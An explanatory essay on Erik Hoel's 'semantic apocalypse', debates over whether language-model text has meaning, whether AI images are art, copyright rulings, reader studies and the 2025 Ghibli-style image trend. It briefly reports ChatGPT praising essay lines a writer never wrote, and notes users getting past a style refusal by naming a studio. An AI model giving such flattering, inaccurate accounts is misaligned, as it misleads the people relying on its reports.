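# Erik Hoel on AI art, culture and the "semantic apocalypse"

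## The 2019 essay that predicted a loss of meaning

The "semantic apocalypse" is Erik Hoel's name for a state in which art and language lose their meaning because machines can imitate them without limit. Hoel is an American neuroscientist who works on theories of consciousness, and a novelist whose first book was *The Revelations* (2021). He originally put *The semantic apocalypse* (2019) on a blog that no longer exists, and it then became the first essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. His later writing on AI and culture builds on it.

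The essay concerns generative models, programs that produce new text, images or music resembling the examples they were trained on. A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is trained to predict the next "token", a fragment of text that is often only part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that continuation more probable. No step in the procedure specifies what any word stands for. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Image and music generators differ in detail, but they also extract patterns from existing works and produce new works that fit them.

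Hoel also borrows the engineers' term "latent space", which usually means the internal coordinates in which a model places its examples, with similar things close together. He uses it for the range of possible outputs that the learned patterns imply, including works nobody ever made. He had watched a woman demonstrate a network she had trained on the Metropolitan Museum's collection. She could drag a cursor to blend ancient Egyptian pottery into Grecian urns, with objects in between that no culture ever produced.

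### From pattern to "pure syntax"

Neural networks, the webs of adjustable numbers behind all these models, are in Hoel's phrase "pattern completers, not pattern inventors". Given the opening notes of a piece, a network will supply the rest. The patterns in an artist's body of work also imply other works that the artist could have made but didn't. Hoel's example is Hildegard of Bingen, the twelfth-century abbess and composer, whose liturgies belong to a much larger set, most of which she never wrote. In the novel *Flatland*, the two-dimensional hero sees a passing sphere only as a circle that grows and shrinks. Hoel compares Hildegard's actual music to the circle and the larger set to the sphere. A network that has learned her style can produce other slices of the sphere, and the more an artist has published, the more of these slices a network can produce.

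Hoel hears longing in Hildegard's music and connects it with the visions she had all her life. One of these new liturgies might sound just like her work, but no one's visions or longing led to it. It has syntax, the pattern of signs, without semantics, which is what the signs mean or refer to. Because there is no intentionality behind it, the philosophers' word for a mind's being about something, Hoel concludes that such a work "points to nothing, signifies nothing".

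Hoel later wrote, in *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* (2025), that a single line of verse had set him thinking this way. In 2019 Kane Hsieh published *Transformer Poetry*, a collection for which he gave GPT-2 the openings of famous poems to continue. After the first four lines of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 ("Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"), the model added seven more. Most of them are flat lines about grass, rain and fog, and they ignore the metre. The last is "Thou hast not a thousand days to tell me thou art beautiful."

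Hoel found that line affecting. He wrote that it signifies a loss, or the fragility between lovers, although the AI that produced it never loved anyone or lived through a day. He also claims that the line signifies nothing. The two claims can hardly both be true, and Hoel does not say which he would give up.

He then asks the reader to imagine a web page that shows a new, perfect Shakespeare sonnet each time they refresh it, and the dread of clicking again and again. This adds a worry about quantity to the worry that no mind stood behind the poem. If the missing mind were the only problem, one such sonnet would be as bad as a million, and if quantity were the only problem, a million good sonnets by humans would do the same harm. The 2019 essay does not separate the two worries. Hoel did not propose a mechanism for how quantity does harm until 2025, when he compared it to semantic satiation,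 in which a word seems to lose its meaning when someone repeats it too often.

Chess is a possible counterexample, since people still play and follow it decades after computers began beating the best humans. Hoel grants this, though he finds Magnus Carlsen, whom he considers the best player ever, a rather tragic figure because a phone can beat him. He also mentions the Go champion Lee Se-dol, who retired in 2019 saying that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". But a game imposes arbitrary limits to find out which person wins, so the people are the point of it. Readers of a poem consume the poem itself, and Hoel doubts that a "certified human" sticker on it would matter much.

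This is in tension with the rest of his case. If audiences want only the product, they will not miss the mind behind it, and if they do miss it, the sticker matters after all. One reader commented under Hoel's essay in May 2021 that Rachmaninoff's music would lose much of its pleasure if a committee turned out to have composed it. One comment proves little, but it suggests that listeners may care who made the music, somewhat as chess fans care who is playing.

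Hoel thinks one kind of writing keeps such a tie to a person. In "Slouching Towards Bethlehem", Joan Didion's report on the hippies of the 1960s, someone at a commune works out the numerology of Didion's name and finds "a double death symbol". Almost forty years later, Didion wrote about the death of her husband and then of her daughter. The passage is chilling because these things happened. Hoel calls this quality "indexical", meaning that the words have a real connection with events, as smoke has with fire. No invented history can have this quality, however detailed. He sees the same need for reality behind the success of autofiction, novels drawn openly from the author's life, such as those of Karl Ove Knausgaard.

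This is weak as an account of literary history. Knausgaard's *My Struggle* appeared in Norwegian between 2009 and 2011, well before any machine could write a passable paragraph, and Hoel himself cites a 2010 book by David Shields that traced the hunger for reality to too much fiction. He says only that it is "almost as if" literature were protecting itself in advance. The Didion example is better, but it supports a different point from the one he uses it to make. Neither the numerologist nor Didion in the 1960s meant the words to foretell those deaths. The words got their significance from what they were connected to in the world, regardless of what anyone intended.

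Hoel thought some forms would resist automation for longer. In 2019 a network could manage a poem or a short article, but its novels collapsed into "nonsensical heaps", with no coherent causation or sense of time and characters who came and went "like ghosts". He allowed that overcoming this might be only a matter of time. By March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was showing off a complete short story by an unreleased model. Hoel complained that it was overwritten and that its best phrase, "a democracy of ghosts", came straight out of Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, but he didn't call it incoherent. Models in 2026 keep track of people, causes and the order of events over far longer stretches than GPT-2 could, so the technical barrier he described no longer protects the novel. Writing a novel worth reading is harder, and coherence alone doesn't show that a model can do it.

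### Can a sentence mean something if nobody means it?

Hoel gets from "no mind meant this" to "this means nothing" in a sentence or two. The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) supply the missing steps in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has the right kind of intention, and that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs have no meaning.

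Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal. Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They base the second premise on how models work. Training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, and the same methods would work just as well on sequences of amino acids. They argue that the output seems meaningful only because readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to form a sentence.

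Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) also use the ant example, but on the other side of the dispute. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* compares ants with a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a false sentence saying that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. He refers to Peano without having any substantive true belief about him, because he got the name from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. The text a model trains on has this kind of history, unlike the ants' marks. Mandelkern and Linzen don't regard this as decisive, because whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of the linguistic community, and membership may require at least a thin intention to use words as others use them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye insist that membership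 does require this intention, and that models lack it.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives a bolder answer and drops the requirement for humans too. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, loses the point. The sentence was false, so it had a meaning, though not the one the speaker intended. On this view, some process has to select an actual word of the language, one with the right causal history, and the conventions of the language then determine its meaning. Similarly, a chess program's outputs are moves in chess even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules.

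This account also covers Sita's case, because she selected the word for the animal, and that selection explains the case without appeal to what she intended. It also answers one of the technical objections. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" identically in both senses. That is true of the input, but Stone and Stojnić point out that the model then adjusts its representation of each word to the surrounding text, so it represents "racket" differently near "tennis" than near "din". In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays, and it praised lines she had never written. Anyone who calls those quotations false must grant that the chatbot's sentences had meaning, which should matter to critics of AI in particular.

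So Stone and Stojnić seem to have the better argument about sentences, and "pure syntax" is too strong a description. GPT-2's line means in English roughly what Hoel first took it to mean, that the beloved has little time left to speak. The word "me" doesn't refer to a real person, but it doesn't have to in a human's sonnet either.

Hoel's claim can survive this in a narrower form. Stone and Stojnić distinguish what a sentence means from what its producer means by it, and they claim only the first for chatbots. They deny that a present-day chatbot makes genuine aesthetic judgments when it calls an essay "stunning". So the line about the thousand days can have a meaning even if nobody was pleading with anybody. This distinction also fits Hoel's musical example better than his own vocabulary did. Melodies don't have dictionary meanings, and Hildegard's never referred to anything in the way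 that "Peano" refers to Peano. Hoel heard a person expressing something in her melodies, and the imitation lacks that expression.

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues for a related claim, that language models have no artistic intention of their own because they sample from a distribution over the next token. Programmers can give a model an inner monologue, but on this view the monologue is kitsch too, because a model writes it. The paper's conclusion is partly about quality, since it holds that without an inner life, a model has a limited ability to find original ideas that matter to people. Hoel's web page is meant to disturb even if every sonnet on it is perfect, so evidence about how well models write would not affect his worry.

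Perhaps, though, a mind does stand behind the machine's text, or many minds. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explores the idea that a model's words get their meaning from the human writing it learned from, somewhat as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. One of Hoel's readers put this more grandly in 2022, saying that "the human aggregate" is talking in the sonnet line. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps its author's meaning because it keeps the author's text, whereas a model can compose new text. New names are also a problem for the photocopy comparison. When asked to rename a historical figure, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life was plainly Robespierre's, though no earlier text had used that name for him. Even if the aggregate view is right, it gives Hoel less than he wants, because what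 moves him in Hildegard is one woman's longing.

### The doubt at the end, and Bakker's older apocalypse

Hoel then casts some doubt on his own distinction between humans and machines. He writes of neural networks that "they can never begin, but they can always finish", and wonders whether humans have ever done anything else. He quotes Mark Twain's remark that "as a rule we do not think, we only imitate", and suggests that perhaps words never had meaning in the way people thought. In the last lines, he says that humans did not write all of the essay, but he does not identify the part they didn't write.

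If the doubt is sound, the contrast between completing and beginning fails. The point about intentionality is less affected, because a man who tells his wife something millions of husbands have said before is imitating but may still mean it.

The Canadian fantasy novelist R. Scott Bakker used the phrase "semantic apocalypse" before Hoel's essay, which does not mention him. *The Semantic Apocalypse* (Srnicek, 2008) introduced a lecture Bakker had given at the University of Western Ontario, subtitled "Neuroscience and the Semantic Apocalypse". Bakker claimed in the lecture that the results of brain science threaten ideas of meaning and the self more radically than any literary theory had. His thriller *Neuropath*, from the same year, is set in a world where neuroscience "has already proved the worst fears", according to a review in Strange Horizons.

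Bakker's reasoning is clearest on blame. People judge one another by quick rules that rely on very little information, and those rules stop working when the causes of behaviour become known. Teachers once called a pupil lazy, but the word becomes improper when a learning disability explains the same conduct. In *Enlightenment How?*, Bakker (2018) adds the case of a killer who acts out a dream while partly asleep. A court two centuries ago would have punished the killer in full, whereas a modern one might well let the killer go. Each new explanation further weakens the grounds for holding anyone responsible, and Bakker thinks that no redefinition of "responsibility" will restore them.

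By then the argument covered machines as well as neuroscience. In *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, an interview with Krašovec and Bauer, Bakker imagined a hundred thousand chatbots for every human, all built to trigger social reflexes that evolved when only humans could trigger them. He called the result a kind of habitat destruction.

Both writers came to fear a flood of machine-generated language, but they disagree about what it would destroy. Hoel treats the human mind as the source of meaning and faults machines for lacking a mind. Bakker thinks the mind's picture of itself as a source of meaning was always a useful shortcut, and that science was already undermining it before machines could write poetry.

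## What makes something art: the 2022 argument and its critics

Hoel's essay on the semantic apocalypse was mostly about words and music. By 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E could turn a typed description into a picture, and Hoel extended his argument to images in *AI-art isn't art*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. The earlier essay held that machine works are syntax without semantics, while *AI-art isn't art* is about what makes something art.

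It begins in a Japanese museum that collects rocks resembling faces. Two holes and a line are generally enough for people to see a face, an illusion that scientists call pareidolia. Wind and rain shaped the rocks and meant nothing by it. Hoel thinks a DALL-E picture resembles art in the way such a rock resembles a face. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is art only if a conscious maker communicates some of their experience through it.
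2. Image generators are not conscious.
3. The person who types the prompt contributes too little to count as the maker.
4. So a picture that comes about in this way is not art.

Hoel does not set out the steps like this, and readers can easily miss the step about the person at the keyboard. The argument depends on that step because a camera isn't conscious either.

### Art as communication

Hoel supports the first premise mostly by citing earlier writers. The critic John Berger wrote that a viewer of a picture is "looking at a looking". Leo Tolstoy, in *What Is Art?* (1897), defined art as one person using outward signs to pass on feelings they have lived through, so that others live through them too. Hoel compares this to a contagion and allows that the feeling may mutate. He finds the same impulse in the prehistoric hand paintings of Chauvet cave, which he reads as meaning "I was here".

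Hoel distinguishes a work's intrinsic properties, which it carries from its maker's mind, from its extrinsic properties, which are on the surface, such as colour and form. Anyone who cares only about the surface will call any striking image art. Hoel objects that "art" then becomes another word for "beautiful" and includes even a fine view. He dismisses the definition "whatever is in an art gallery" on the same grounds, but too quickly, since that definition does exclude a natural view.

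Hoel uses Walter Benjamin's 1935 essay on art and mechanical reproduction to argue that a work's origin matters even when nobody can see a difference. Benjamin held that even the most perfect reproduction lacks the "aura" of the original, which comes from its unique existence in a particular place. People prize a real Leonardo over a forgery even if they cannot tell the two apart. Hoel infers that two indistinguishable paintings, one by a person and one by a machine, can also differ in a way that matters, and he calls the machine's painting a forgery "of the meaning behind art".

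The example shows that people care where a painting came from, but not that they care about intention in particular. A forger consciously intends every stroke, and a postcard of a Leonardo still conveys much of what Leonardo was communicating, yet both the forgery and the postcard lack the original's aura. Benjamin also wrote that it makes no sense to ask for the "authentic" print of a photograph, and he concluded that art's function had changed, not that photographs weren't art. So Benjamin helps Hoel against people who think that only the surface counts, but Hoel's definition has to rely on Tolstoy.

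Hoel argues in a footnote against machine consciousness, saying that DALL-E has none of the features that the leading neuroscientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace (a hub that shares information across the whole system) or connections that carry signals back to earlier stages. It is active only when someone sends it a prompt. Hoel grants that nobody can prove it isn't conscious, and adds that even a primitive machine consciousness would not have human intentionality. His argument is about the techniques of 2022. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective replied that if emotion is fundamentally the experience or anticipation of reward and punishment, engineers could build a system that has emotions and expresses them. Hoel would then need a reason other than lack of feeling to deny that its pictures are art.

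Tolstoy called work counterfeit art if it copied the effects of earlier art without any feeling its maker had lived through. He blamed art schools, which taught students to transmit other artists' feelings in those artists' ways. Hoel expects AI to produce counterfeits far more cheaply, and compares this to the film industry's use of temporary music. While cutting a film, an editor lays music from an earlier film over the scenes. The director gets used to this "temp" score and tells the composer to imitate it as closely as copyright allows. Hoel blames this practice for the forgettable music in Marvel films.

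But people wrote the Marvel scores and painted the pictures Tolstoy despised. If their work is counterfeit, a conscious maker is not enough to make something art, and much human work fails Hoel's test, as DALL-E's images do. He could answer that a composer can at least draw on experience, while an image generator has none.

### The patron at the keyboard

One of Hoel's prompts asked for a Grant Wood painting of a robot head with flowers growing out of the top, and DALL-E returned several. Nobody who commissions a painting seriously claims to be the real artist. Hoel thinks someone who types a one-sentence prompt is in "exactly the same" position, including paying a fee.

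A commissioned portrait is still art, because somebody painted it. The comparison with a patron can therefore show that the user is not the artist, but only the premise about consciousness can show that there is no artist at all. Patrons also differ in how well they know what they want. A filmmaker who read the essay had worked for clients with no idea and for others with a clear vision, and thought the vision led to better work.

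The most common objection in the comments was that choosing among a machine's pictures is an intentional act. One commenter replied that this was weak, because the user just asks and receives, while someone who makes art from found objects has to go out, get them and arrange them. An artist who uses pareidolia in their own work applied the objection to the rock museum. This reader thought the collection was art because, although each face is an accident, a person with an eye for faces picked out the rocks and assembled them.

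Ted Chiang (2024) recounts in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at the twenty in an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Miller wrote detailed prompts and had the program rework the results repeatedly. Chiang, a science-fiction writer who agrees with Hoel on most of this, accepts that a person who works with such fine control can deserve to be called an artist.

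Chiang's own test for art is how many choices the artist makes. A story of ten thousand words takes something like ten thousand choices, conscious or unconscious, while a prompt of a hundred words contains about a hundred. The program supplies the rest, and the result is bland if it averages what other writers have done or derivative if it mimics one writer. Photography also looked automatic until people discovered how many choices a camera allows. Chiang doubts that image generators will develop the same way, because their makers want to sell a product that takes little effort. Miller has said he couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E.

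Matteo Wong replied in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024) that artists have often given up choices on purpose. A famous Dada collage consists of strips of paper that the artist dropped and pasted where they landed. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnar let simple algorithms place her lines and shapes. The French art establishment once ridiculed Monet and Manet for pictures that seemed to need less work than academic realism. Wong agrees with Chiang that AI programs have no intentions and are not artists, but thinks a person can make art with them.

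These examples would refute a rule that art requires a minimum number of choices, but Hoel doesn't set one. Whoever dropped the paper still decided to let gravity determine the composition and to keep the result. Hoel even accepts Duchamp's readymades, manufactured objects exhibited as art, because of their audacity, context and arrangement. If one bold decision can turn a urinal into art, it could presumably do the same for a generated image. Hoel's answer is that when everything is a readymade, "it's not an art gallery, it's a scrapyard". That is a fair complaint once there are many such images, but it gives no reason to reject the first one.

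Falltide's essay *The Authorlessness of AI Art* tries to use Tolstoy's definition to show that the prompter isn't the artist. If a prompt could fully express a feeling, the prompt would already be the work of art, and the picture would be unnecessary. If it can't, the feeling never reaches the model. The feelings of the artists in the training data are also lost, because the model blends so many of their works that only a general style remains. However, photographers look through their shots and keep the one that expresses what they felt, without ever describing the feeling to the camera. Miller could do the same with 100,000 images.

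### What American copyright law requires of an author

US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so officials have had to decide whether writing prompts is authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concluded that with current tools prompting is not authorship, because prompts alone give the user too little control. The Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture omitted some details in the prompt and added many others, including the cat's colouring and an incongruous human hand holding the paper, and the same prompt later produced a very different cat.

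The Copyright Office also compared prompting to commissioning an artist, and considered the prompter's position weaker than the patron's, because a patron can oversee a human artist and understand what the artist contributes. In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times is only "re-rolling" the dice, copyright doesn't reward effort alone, and picking the best result isn't authorship. Some people had compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's painting, since he could not control exactly where the paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and physically carried out these choices himself. People can still own copyright in their creative changes to generated images, their arrangement of the images, and any of their own work that remains visible in the output. The Office said its conclusion might change if prompts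 later give users more control.

Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of a picture. In March 2025, in the only appeals ruling so far, a federal court held that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Because Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture, the courts did not have to decide how much human direction would make someone the author, and that question remains open.

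Jason Allen's case does raise that question. His *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen made it with more than 600 prompts to the image generator Midjourney and then edited it in Photoshop, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). In its January 2026 response to Allen's motion for summary judgment, the Copyright Office argued that he had supplied ideas and picked a favourite. It said he could probably have registered his own alterations if he had disclaimed the rest. The case was still before the court in July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported Allen's claim that he had spent over 100 hours on the image. In May 2026, Ankit Sahni sued over a sunset photograph he had taken and then had AI software redo in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

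Even a clear ruling would not settle whether Hoel is right, because the Copyright Office considers who determined the details of the picture, while Hoel considers whether anyone is communicating through it. Chiang mentions store-bought greeting cards, which people send knowing that the recipient will realise they didn't write the words. A card can still convey affection because the sender chose it and meant it. Choosing a generated image might convey something in the same way, whether or not the person who chose it could register a copyright.

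### AI as a tool, and the danger of ease

Hoel's argument excludes less than his title suggests. It rules out a picture that someone requests in a sentence and accepts unchanged, but it allows AI as "a more complex paintbrush" for artists whose own consciousness guides the work at some point. An illustrator who uses AI for background textures clearly qualifies, and Miller almost certainly does too. Allen is a harder case, because Hoel doesn't say how much guidance is enough. In 2022 he thought the technology's limits might keep artists involved, since DALL-E could not count and had trouble with several characters in one frame. Image generators have since overcome most of these faults, so artists can no longer rely on such limits to protect their role.

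In a later essay, *A green screen for thought itself*, Hoel worries about the permitted uses as well. The essay discusses a remark by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that the world is "a museum of passion projects". Anyone who has tried to add a room to a house knows how much labour goes into every building, and Hoel thinks the same is true of the best books, films and music. He fears that AI will make things so easy to produce that their makers lose the passion to make them well. As an example, he contrasts Peter Jackson's *Lord of the Rings* films with the later *Hobbit* films, which he thinks failed because the film-makers gave up gritty craft for the ease of computer-generated imagery.

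The charge here is that the person behind the picture will care less, whereas the 2022 argument is that there is no such person. This is a prediction about how people behave, so evidence could refute it, as it could not refute a definition. The films are not very good evidence, since *The Lord of the Rings* also used a great deal of computer-generated imagery, including for Gollum, one of its most admired characters. Miller's months of work show that an easy tool doesn't force anyone to be lazy. But Miller used DALL-E in a way that Chiang suspects its makers never intended, and most users have no reason to go to such trouble.

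### Blind tests and labels

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers to sort fifty pictures into human and AI work. About 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Participants' two favourite pictures were by AI, as were six of their top ten. Alexander had chosen the pictures, so human taste had played a part in selecting the AI images.

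Brian Porter and Edouard Machery removed that advantage in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024). They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Dickinson and Plath, and used the first five it produced for each. They then showed 1,634 people, most of whom did not read poetry regularly, five poems by one of the poets and five AI imitations. The participants correctly identified whether a poem was human or AI 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suspect that non-experts preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the real ones for AI incoherence.

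Expert readers are harder to please, but they can also come to prefer AI writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, compared short passages in which graduate-trained writers and AI models imitated fifty award-winning authors. When the models were given only prompts, expert readers who did not know the source strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions. Their preference was much stronger for fidelity to the author's style (an odds ratio of about 8, where 1 means no preference) than for writing quality (about 1.9).

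These results don't refute Hoel's definition, because it concerns how a work came to exist, which a blind test hides. Hoel had already granted that a machine's painting might be indistinguishable from a person's. The results do count against the prediction that imitation always leads to "lukewarm mediocrity", at least for short pieces.

They are also a problem for Tolstoy's idea of art as contagion, in which artists pass on their feelings through outward signs. In Hoel's terms, those signs are extrinsic properties. If a machine can produce signs that move people just as much, readers can't tell from being moved that anyone has communicated with them. They have to learn that from somewhere else, such as a label.

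Porter and Machery's participants rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, whether or not it had. The cartoonist Matthew Inman, whom Falltide quotes, describes feeling "deflated" when he learns that a picture is AI art, even if it moved him a moment before. Both reactions are what one would expect if Hoel is right that audiences value a connection with the maker. But people might also mark down AI work because they expect it to be shoddy or resent what it does to artists' jobs. Even if they do miss the connection, that shows only that they value the work less, and it could still be art.

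Haverals and Martin (2025) give a further reason for caution in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct ones and some saw false ones. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages labelled as human. Among thirteen AI models given the same task, the bias was 34.3 points. Disappointment at the lack of a human author presumably doesn't explain the models' bias. They may have learned the preference from human writing, and some of the human participants may likewise have been following a convention about what people should admire.

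Prize judges do not always mark AI work down. Two of the judges at the Colorado State Fair later said that they hadn't realised Midjourney was an AI program, but would have given Allen the prize anyway. In January 2024 Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary awards, and then said that about 5 per cent of the winning novel came word for word from ChatGPT. Kudan had used it for a chatbot's replies in the story, which is consistent with Hoel's argument because a novelist was using AI as a tool.

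## The Studio Ghibli images of March 2025 and the dispute over them

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and within days social media filled with users' photographs and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. People called this "Ghiblification". Hoel published *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* two days after the release and presented the trend as the start of what he had predicted in 2019. The essay argued that AI pictures damage the art people already have, which could be true even if his 2022 argument that AI pictures are not art is wrong.

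### How a family photograph started the trend

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's previous image generators, were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it, much as a language model produces a sentence. It can also take a picture as input and return an altered version, so a user could upload a snapshot and ask for it in another style.

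Grant Slatton, whom Elton (2025) describes as a relatively obscure tech entrepreneur, turned a family photo into a Ghibli-style image and posted it. Elton reports that the post got more than 43 million views in a couple of days, while Hoel, writing earlier, reported 20 million. Other users converted the "Disaster Girl" meme, in which a small girl smiles in front of a burning house, and a picture of the Turkish pistol shooter who won an Olympic silver medal with one hand in his pocket. *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports that a cat owner in Germany planned to print the cat's portrait and hang it on the wall. Sam Altman made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture.

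More than 130 million users created over 700 million images in the first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour on 31 March. OpenAI's totals cover all images, not only Ghibli-style ones, and average a little over five per user.

OpenAI had added a refusal that triggers when a user asks for a picture in the style of a living artist, but it told reporters that it "permits broader studio styles". Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed many of its films, was 84 at the time, so a request that named him should have failed, but users could get much the same picture by naming his studio. Some users got a copyright warning even when they named only the studio. The Decoder suggested that these warnings might be a quirk of the language model rather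 than a deliberate restriction.

Copyright generally does not protect a style. The lawyer Josh Weigensberg told O'Brien and Parvini that this might not settle the matter, because someone could freeze a frame of *Spirited Away* and find substantially similar elements in the generator's output. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had permission to train on the films, and the company did not answer when reporters asked if it had a licence. Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing the makers of other image generators, objected that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products.

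Hoel suspects that OpenAI chose the Ghibli style deliberately. Its launch announcement showed a photo being turned into anime, and he found the model worse at other anime styles. He thinks OpenAI trains its models to imitate artists its staff like, and compares this case to the unreleased writing model that borrowed "a democracy of ghosts" from Nabokov, a favourite of some of the people who worked on it. This is possible, but Ghibli's films are so famous that a model trained on pictures from the internet would probably learn their look well without any such preference.

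### What Miyazaki was talking about

Critics of the trend circulated a clip in which Miyazaki calls a piece of AI animation "an insult to life itself". Hoel thought it ironic that people online had chosen to imitate a man so well known for hating AI. The clip comes from a documentary that the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed in November 2016, and Loveridge (2016) described the scene at the time in *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'*. A team from the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory showed Miyazaki a computer model of a human body that had learned to move forward quickly, with no concept of pain. The body writhed and dragged itself along by its head, and a presenter suggested that the technique could be used for zombies. Miyazaki talked about a disabled friend whose arm is so stiff that even a high five is hard for him, and said that whoever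 makes such things "has no idea what pain is".

So Miyazaki was not talking about image generators or imitations of his own films. But he added that he would never wish to use "this technology" in his work, which is a wider rejection. His complaint about pain is also close to Hoel's view, taken from Tolstoy, that a work should pass on something its maker has lived through.

Studio Ghibli said little until 2026. In August Goro Miyazaki, a director at the studio and Hayao's son, said "we didn't think much of it" and that the trend would be a problem only if someone made a lot of money from it (GamesRadar+, *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*). The headline's "not feeling negative" referred to AI technology in general. In September the producer Toshio Suzuki, who had attended the 2016 presentation, said that Hayao Miyazaki doesn't know what generative AI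 is. Baseel (2026), in *Ghibli’s Toshio Suzuki not impressed by generative AI images*, suspects that Suzuki was exaggerating.

### Hoel's third picture

Hoel tried the generator on a photo of his children reading together and "exclaimed in delight" at the result. By the third picture it was less fun, and "a creeping sadness set in".

Hoel also asked for a copy of a crowd scene that had taken a Ghibli artist 15 months. His prompt took 30 seconds. He admits that the copy is worse, since everyone in it moves the same way and the original's chaos is missing, but he thinks the difference in time "should give everyone pause". A reader objected that the comparison was misleading because the 15 months went into an animated scene full of distinct people, while Hoel had produced a still image of a crowd with identical faces. Hoel replied that he broadly agreed, but that the technology would keep improving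 and that he was writing about a worry for the future, which might not come true.

His main claim holds even if the copies are not good, because AI companies only have to "flood people with close-enough creations such that the originals feel less meaningful". In The Intrinsic Perspective, he supports this by saying that many people report such a change in themselves, and he quotes one of them. He then describes his family's weekly viewing of *My Neighbor Totoro* and predicts that he will feel more distant from the film when they next watch it that weekend, because "Totoro will just be more Ghibli".

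### From a repeated word to a flooded culture

Hoel explains how copies could do this through semantic satiation, the brief loss of a word's meaning when someone repeats it many times. He demonstrates it by printing "Ghibli" dozens of times. Nobody knows exactly why satiation happens, but he describes two possible mechanisms. In neural habituation, neurons that keep firing release less neurotransmitter and respond more weakly, so the signal from the brain's language areas may no longer trigger the word's usual associations, leaving only the sound. Alternatively, people may stop attending to the word's meaning and notice only its letters and syllables. Hoel thinks the same can happen to a culture, because imitation is a form of repetition and enough of it should leave art "stripped of meaning, pure syntax".

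The comparison is weakest on timing. A satiated word regains its meaning soon after the repetition stops, as anyone who tries Hoel's demonstration with "Ghibli" will find. People saw the Ghibli pictures over days and weeks, with sleep and many other pictures in between, so tired neurons of the kind he describes would have had time to recover. A shift of attention could last longer because it might become a habit. Someone who has learned to spot pastel skies and gentle smiles as a formula may keep noticing it while watching *Totoro*.

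But people who learn to recognize a formula can also learn to notice what it lacks. One of Hoel's readers brought up Edison's "tone tests" of 1915 to 1925, in which audiences could not tell a live singer from a phonograph once the curtain was down. The singers helped by imitating the machine, but the reader argued that nobody would be fooled today because listeners have learned what a phonograph leaves out. Another reader, who had made AI pictures for some time, gradually noticed that they lacked purpose and complex composition, and said they admired real artists far more as a result.

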